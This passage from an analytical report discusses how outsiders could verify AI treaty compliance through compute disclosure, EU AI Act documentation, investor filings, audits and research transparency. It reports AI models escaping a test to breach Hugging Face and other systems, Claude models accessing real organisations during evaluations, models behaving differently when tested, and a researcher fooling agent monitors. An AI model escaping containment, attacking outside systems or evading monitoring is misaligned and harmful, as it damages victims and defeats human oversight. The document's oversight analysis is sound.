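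A secret laboratory would still struggle to turn small experiments into a frontier model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations give different benefits at different scales. A violator would therefore need many more chips to find out which ideas were worth using. If inspectors monitored the world's large clusters, they could review the training code for unpublished methods. Scher thinks this would be especially valuable, though it would miss large clusters that the inspectors didn't know about.

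Governments could also read what researchers publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, already collects scientific papers for this purpose. But Scher expects monitoring of public AI research to work only against "non-covert rulebreakers", who might publish for ideological reasons or organise events. He Jiankui, who announced his gene-edited babies on YouTube, was this kind of rulebreaker. A government running a secret programme would not publish, and it could do far more damage than academics who might, because Scher expects the academics to make slow progress, if any.

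Scher has more confidence in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers for detecting secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial crime offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward might persuade a researcher to report a hidden AI project. This seems more promising than relying on the project to publish its work, but it requires an insider willing to talk. If AI systems come to do most of the research, secret projects will need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

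Publishing methods can also help violators. If people running a secret project can read how DeepSeek fixed its training problems, they don't have to solve those problems themselves. Scher's list therefore includes reviewing research in restricted fields before publication and keeping existing algorithms secret. Such an agreement would make some technical papers rarer, but it wouldn't need to make training compute secret, because nobody can learn how to build a model from the total.

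### Banned capabilities

Outsiders need test results to check compliance with a ban on capabilities. One success can show that a model has a banned ability. A model that fails every test may still have it, because a better prompt or more training might bring it out.

Developers publish more of this evidence now than they did when they were more open about technical details. OpenAI did not test GPT-3 for hacking, but in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. If an agreement had banned models at that level, OpenAI would have revealed its own breach by publishing the card. Outsiders can also test released models, although safeguards may hide some of what the models can do.

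A model's size and training compute would add little to this evidence, because researchers cannot reliably use them to predict which abilities a model will have. These figures could still help inspectors notice unexplained improvements. If an agreement had frozen both compute and research, a sudden improvement in a company's models would suggest that someone had broken one of the rules. Scher proposes testing for such gains but treats them only as a reason to investigate further. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so they may behave differently during them.

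None of this works for models that outsiders don't know about. Companies use some models only internally, and a ban on capabilities would presumably cover those too.

An agreement might also forbid AI systems from largely running their own development. Anthropic has published more about this than any technical paper did before 2023, when models could do very little of the work. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

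This is useful information from a company that withholds its models' size and training compute. If an agreement set a limit of, say, 50%, outsiders could see how quickly Anthropic was approaching it. But the figure depends heavily on what counts as leading a piece of research, and *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks. A company at 55% could get back below the limit by adopting a slightly stricter definition. Anthropic also based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

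### How the public learned of attacks by AI models

Showing that a model has attacked an outside system requires the developer's records of the model's actions or evidence from the victim's computers. Several incidents in 2026 show how this evidence reaches the public.

The first report came from a victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that the company had detected and stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent earlier that week. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. When the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Open weights played no known part in the attack itself.

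The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI gave the dates in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent get forbidden internet access, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May incident was. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

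On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, five days after Hugging Face's announcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that the alert came three days after Hugging Face went public.

OpenAI released further details gradually. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had not explained how the models worked together or how its internal controls might have failed. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services, but didn't name the services. Fortune reported that one company, Modal Labs, came forward itself.

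OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all found by the next day, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

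The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic said in a later assessment that it found this one in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Having to prepare for METR's investigation therefore led Anthropic to a more accurate count before the investigation had properly begun.

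The table shows how long each incident went unreported. Meta also disclosed one that summer.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | Mainly 10–13 July | Hugging Face that week, OpenAI on 19 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role disclosed on 21 July |
| Three incidents involving Claude | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
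| Fourth incident involving Claude | January | Anthropic, August | After 31 August |

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because a testing environment that should have been sealed off was connected to the internet and Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the later assessment, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards believing the targets were simulated, and that the models had been reckless. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but outsiders could hardly have made the correction without the records.

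### Who could have checked

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in the journal Science, Thorsten Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for reporting the incidents, but argues that outside those companies "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened". This is slightly too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, which discovered the intrusion itself and reconstructed much of it, though it could not tell whose models were responsible. Holz seems to be right about the Anthropic incidents, since two of the victims had not noticed them and other outsiders had even less chance of finding out.

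Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required the companies to disclose them. They are arguing for a bill that would license such institutions, but their description is fair. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, did review the OpenAI incident and published 91 pages on it, but Fortune reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July.

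More technical openness would not have exposed these attacks. If OpenAI and Anthropic had published a paper like GPT-3's for every model they released, readers would have learned the models' sizes, training data and compute, but not that the models had attacked anyone. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it probably wouldn't have had a paper.

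These incidents are therefore poor evidence that the decline in technical openness hides breaches. Outsiders could not have learned about a model's conduct from the old papers either, and companies now report some incidents in detail. Secrecy is much more likely to hide breaches of compute limits and bans on training methods, because developers have stopped publishing facts that would have been direct evidence.

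Recent reports also may not show how companies would behave under an agreement, because no international agreement penalised OpenAI or Anthropic for what their models had done. OpenAI's victim had already gone public and contacted law enforcement, so staying quiet would have been risky. Anthropic had more choice because the organisations it reached hadn't noticed the attacks, but it still disclosed them. A company that faced a large fine or an order to stop training might decide differently.

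The old technical papers were voluntary too. OpenAI could have left the compute figure out of the GPT-3 paper, and probably would have if it had been breaking a compute cap. But most large developers routinely published such figures, so a missing one might have made people suspicious. Developers have no comparable habit of reporting incidents, so when a company reports none, outsiders can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody looked, or the company chose not to disclose what it found.

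### Silence as a clue

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) discovered a secret weapons programme from a gap in scientific journals. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. While serving as an air force lieutenant during the war, he kept looking for new research on uranium. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says that articles on the subject had appeared regularly in foreign publications before the war and then disappeared. Flyorov concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were trying to build an atomic bomb.

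Flyorov's inference was right. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists who foresaw nuclear weapons tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions as early as the spring of 1939.

He could easily have been wrong, though. The Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists had moved to war work. American physicists might have stopped publishing on fission because they too had moved to other war work.

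It isn't clear that Flyorov's inference changed anything, either. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 about the need for a Soviet nuclear programme, but Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. A 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb notes that Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The missing papers gave Flyorov good reason to suspect a secret project, but the stolen report was much stronger evidence.

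Flyorov could draw his conclusion because he knew what normal publishing looked like. Missing details are weaker evidence of a breach when innocent companies also withhold them. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is breaking a compute cap, and the company stops publishing its training compute after always having done so. If 90% of violators and 10% of innocent companies would stop, the chance of a breach rises to about 32%. If every violator and 95% of innocent companies withhold the figure, its absence raises the chance only to about 5.2%.

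For most closed frontier models, the developer already withholds training compute, so outsiders will learn almost nothing from the absence of a compute figure in the next system card. If the developer later breaks a compute cap, it won't have to stop publishing anything to hide the breach. General secrecy therefore deprives outsiders of both the missing facts and the pattern of disclosure that would let them notice a change.

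When publication stops on only one subject, outsiders also learn where to look. Flyorov learned that the Americans were hiding something about fission specifically. If a company is silent about architecture, data, compute and training methods alike, an outsider who does become suspicious can't tell which rule the company might be breaking. Publication delays make this harder still. Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes strategic papers for six months, so publications on a subject could stop for that long for purely commercial reasons. If an agreement required officials to check papers before publication, as Scher suggests, whole fields might stop publishing even if everyone was complying.

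An omission could still be a useful clue when a developer regularly publishes the missing information. OpenAI routinely reports how well its new models perform at hacking, so people would notice if its next system card left this out. They would also notice if Anthropic stopped reporting how much of its research Claude leads, although Anthropic began doing so only recently.

DeepSeek published V3's chip-hours prominently but did not do the same for V4. Under a compute cap, this omission would be a good reason to ask DeepSeek for the number. It is probably innocent, since the published size and token count put V4-Pro's main training run at about a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

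## Disclosure required by law or made to auditors

Since August 2026, at least one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, has been able to demand figures like V4's chip-hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record the architecture, size and training compute of models they sell in the EU. The AI Office enforces these rules and can ask for the record, but the public can't. Developers may now have to hand over many of the facts they used to publish in papers, but regulators, investors and outside reviewers each get a different selection.

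### What the law makes public

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train each general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The summary covers the kinds of data, the amounts in broad ranges, the sources, and some details of processing, such as how the developer removed illegal content. It doesn't cover architecture, model size or compute. To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks for less detail about some sources than others.

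The Commission says developers must list the top 10% of the domains they have scraped, with a lower requirement for small companies. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra listed categories of website instead, which seems to fall short of the requirement.

Most large developers ignored the rule at first. It applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the training data in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which Google released that November. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer.

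Many more public summaries appeared after the AI Office gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the AI Accountability Lab's count at that point. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has since found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency* site. Some of the increase may come from better searching, because the researchers found several summaries, including Google's and Anthropic's, only by stumbling on the right web page.

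California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data, saying, for example, where it came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and no details of particular datasets, though the law may not require more.

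Outsiders can't easily check these summaries. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that nobody can test a model for texts they haven't thought of, so omissions are very hard to detect. Neither law requires developers to state what share of their data is computer code, so neither would help enforce the 5% limit that Scher suggests.

California's SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, is mainly about safety. It applies to developers that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. From 2027 the office will publish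 anonymised summaries of these reports.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a model's size, training data or compute, and it lets them remove trade secrets from what they do publish. Compliance still reveals a little about compute, because a company that publishes a safety plan because the law applies to it is acknowledging that it has at least started a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If an international agreement capped training runs at that level, publishing the plan would come close to admitting a violation, though it wouldn't show which model broke the cap or by how much.

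### What European regulators can ask for

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires developers to document information for regulators, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, training compute, training time and energy use, and the amount and origin of its data. These items cover most of what Brown and colleagues published about GPT-3, as well as the training time, which they did not publish.

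The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, turns the list into a questionnaire and specifies who may see each answer. The AI Office gets the most precise figures, EU countries' national authorities get rougher ones, and companies that build products on the model get even less information. The table compares these disclosures with the public summary.

| Item | Public | Companies building on the model | National authorities | AI Office |
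|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Nothing | About 20 words | About 20 words, plus 100 on the design | Same as national authorities |
| Total parameters | Nothing | A range | A range | Two significant figures |
| Amount of training data | A broad range | Nothing | One significant figure | Two significant figures |
| Training method | Nothing | Nothing | About 400 words | About 400 words |
| Training compute | Nothing | Nothing | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
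| Training time | Nothing | Nothing | A range | Days and chip-days |
| Energy use | Nothing | Nothing | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

The AI Office could tell from a compute total given to two significant figures that a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP had exceeded a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but outsiders with only an estimate could not.

The form gives national authorities only the order of magnitude of training compute, but it gives them energy use to two significant figures. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B, at the same efficiency, would use about 57 gigawatt-hours. An authority that knew the type of chip could therefore estimate the compute fairly well.

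The descriptions of architecture and training are much less useful. A developer can say in twenty words that a model is a mixture-of-experts transformer, but the GPT-3 paper gave the number of layers and the width. A developer could probably describe its training method in 400 words without mentioning that it had rewarded the model for the contents of its reasoning, which OpenAI has done by accident. The AI Office would have to ask about that separately.

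Regulators receive the completed form only if the AI Office asks for it. The Office must state a legal basis and purpose, request only the items it strictly needs, and keep the answers confidential. Developers must, however, notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which it is presumed under the Act to pose a "systemic risk". Most open-source models below that level are exempt from the documentation rules. By the rule of six, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run came to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, so it may be exempt.

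The law's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The model mainly responsible for attacking Hugging Face was a research prototype, so OpenAI may never have had to fill in a form for it.

### Enforcement so far

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office can demand documents and access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers might reveal more about a hidden training run than any form would.

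The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, didn't say which companies had received them.

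In October the attacks by AI models became a test of the new powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and says lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

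These questions are mostly about conduct and safety. The AI Office hasn't said that it has asked anyone for a training compute figure, and confidentiality would probably keep any answer from the public.

The EU's AI Office may also struggle to check developers' answers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the strictest rules depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. One of the groups, Pour Demain, has separately argued that the AI Office will have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites its recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if a regulator can't verify a compute figure, it can fine a developer for giving a false answer, which readers of a technical paper can't do.

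### What investors learn

US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose what would matter to investors. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and its filings contain some facts about AI development that no other law makes it publish. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes this figure from one filing, along with the statement that engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company had committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

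Anthropic had already published a figure for the share of code written by Claude, but a figure in a prospectus deserves a little more trust because investors can sue if it is false. What the figure means is still unclear, since people can make most of the decisions even when a model writes most of the code.

The spending figures are too broad to show how much compute went into any one training run. Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this would pay for 5 billion chip-hours. If the chips were H100s running at 35% utilisation, they could do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 60 times a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the total also covers serving customers and running every experiment, so Anthropic could have spent all of it without any run exceeding the cap.

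Securities law doesn't require a company to report parameters, training tokens or FLOP, and a company would include them only if it thought investors needed them. Filings can still be more informative than Anthropic's spending total. When MiniMax and Z.ai went public, they disclosed enough about their research costs for Denain and Wu to estimate the share spent on final training runs. A developer that never sells shares to the public can avoid these rules.

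### What METR saw inside four companies

Some outside reviewers see information that neither the public nor investors can. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk of losing control of the AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies themselves used the models. METR also prepared a private report for each company, according to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026). METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers have given it free use of their models.

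METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort.

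METR also found that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. Outsiders couldn't have established this, and it is directly relevant to a ban on unreadable reasoning. But METR relied partly on the companies' word. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report, notes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that all four "stated that they did not use such architectures". The finding is also out of date for OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra in September.

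Cotra's article describes how little freedom METR had. METR sent the companies a questionnaire, and every question had to be obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than English, but could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the information. When more people saw it, they quickly raised points that the small group had missed.

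Unlike auditors, readers of a technical paper can't question the developer or use an unreleased model, but they can notice things that nobody thought to ask about, such as the mismatched numbers in the GPT-3 paper.

### Auditors without agreed standards

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose making reviews of frontier AI developers more like financial audits. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because some details should stay confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. Under their proposal, auditors would see training processes, records of how a company divides its compute, and the models' internal workings. They could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and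 the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and look at the whole company. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers and say that the third and fourth aren't feasible yet. This seriously limits the use of audits to enforce a prohibition, since a company that has broken one has a strong reason to deceive its auditors.

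Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as part of carrying out a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

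Cotra (2026) thinks this is the wrong order in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that accountants agreed on long ago, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests of its behaviour because training taught it to pass them. Companies' claims about safety are also too vague for an auditor to prove or disprove. If an auditor simply announces that a company's practices are adequate, readers learn the auditor's opinion but have no way to judge it.

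Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competing companies could then copy methods that work, which they can't easily do now because sharing technical details privately with a rival is legally and socially awkward. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the argument about standards. Readers could also see which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. She concedes that evidence can't be fully public. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it explained its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code.

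Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do until those exist. Cotra seems right about the risk of losing control, where experts can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Her argument applies much less to training compute. An auditor who finds in the logs that a run used 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP can say that it broke a cap of 10²⁶ without a settled science of AI risk. The auditor needs only a rule for what to count, such as whether to include the compute used to generate training data.

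### Letting rivals see the research

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, proposes much broader disclosure. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development and regulate it together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is "total research transparency". As Cotra describes the proposal, anyone in the world could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture, and could run the same experiments. The weights and customers' data would stay secret, even from the researchers.

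The plan would make many prohibitions easy to check. If the two countries banned models that reason in unreadable form, Chinese researchers could check an American model's code for compliance. Governments wouldn't need to anticipate every loophole, because competitors would have the expertise and motive to point out violations. The plan would also weaken the reason to develop a risky method, since a company would have to share any advantage it gained.

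Cotra likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order" because it would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project replies that sharing methods would remove one of the main reasons for companies to race. This reply is more convincing as an argument that sharing would make the world safer than as a reason for any one company to agree.

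The security objection is harder to answer, because secret projects could also use the published research. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk and hopes to contain it by limiting how much new research there is to copy. It also considers a narrower version, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside secured data centres and only redacted reports come out. It guesses very roughly that 67% of new algorithmic ideas would leak to outsiders under the full version and 47% under the narrower one. If those guesses are roughly right, secrecy protects less than the companies might hope, because researchers remember many of the ideas and take them outside.

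Total openness could also discourage testing, because a company that had to publish every embarrassing result might run fewer tests that could produce one. Another critic, in a response also titled *AI 2040*, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train their models but objects that the plan lacks procedures for making decisions. Two governments could see the same experiment and still disagree about whether to ban it.

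### Whether another country can rely on a confidential report

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and an American regulator had access to every developer's records. The regulator could do its job well without publishing anything. Its confidential file would serve the United States better than the old technical papers did, because it would cover companies that prefer not to publish and could include models they never release.

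If the American regulator told China that every American training run was below the cap, China couldn't read the file to check. It might suspect the regulator of protecting American companies, because the United States benefits when they are ahead. The United States would have just as much reason to doubt a Chinese regulator's assurances about DeepSeek or Alibaba. An auditor hired by an American company under an accord with the American president is unlikely to reassure China either.

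METR is more independent because it takes no payment, but all four companies in its report were American. The companies also controlled the redactions, so a sceptical foreign government couldn't tell whether a missing passage described a trade secret or a violation.

The EU can demand compute figures from American developers because they want to sell their models in Europe. China has no such power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their services there. The EU's AI Office might review American and Chinese developers' records as a neutral party and announce only whether each developer had complied. But its current job is to enforce European law, both governments would have to trust it, and it would need far more capacity to check what developers reported.

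Publishing compute figures would be an easier way to check compliance with the cap, and it wouldn't reveal developers' training methods. Publishing a false figure would be risky because the Chinese government could compare an American developer's figure with satellite images, chip sales and the developer's other statements, and American researchers could do the same for Chinese companies.

A ban on a training method would be much harder to check this way, because the evidence of compliance is the information that developers have the most reason to protect. Each country would probably have to give the other's inspectors access to its training code and accept that they would learn some of its methods.
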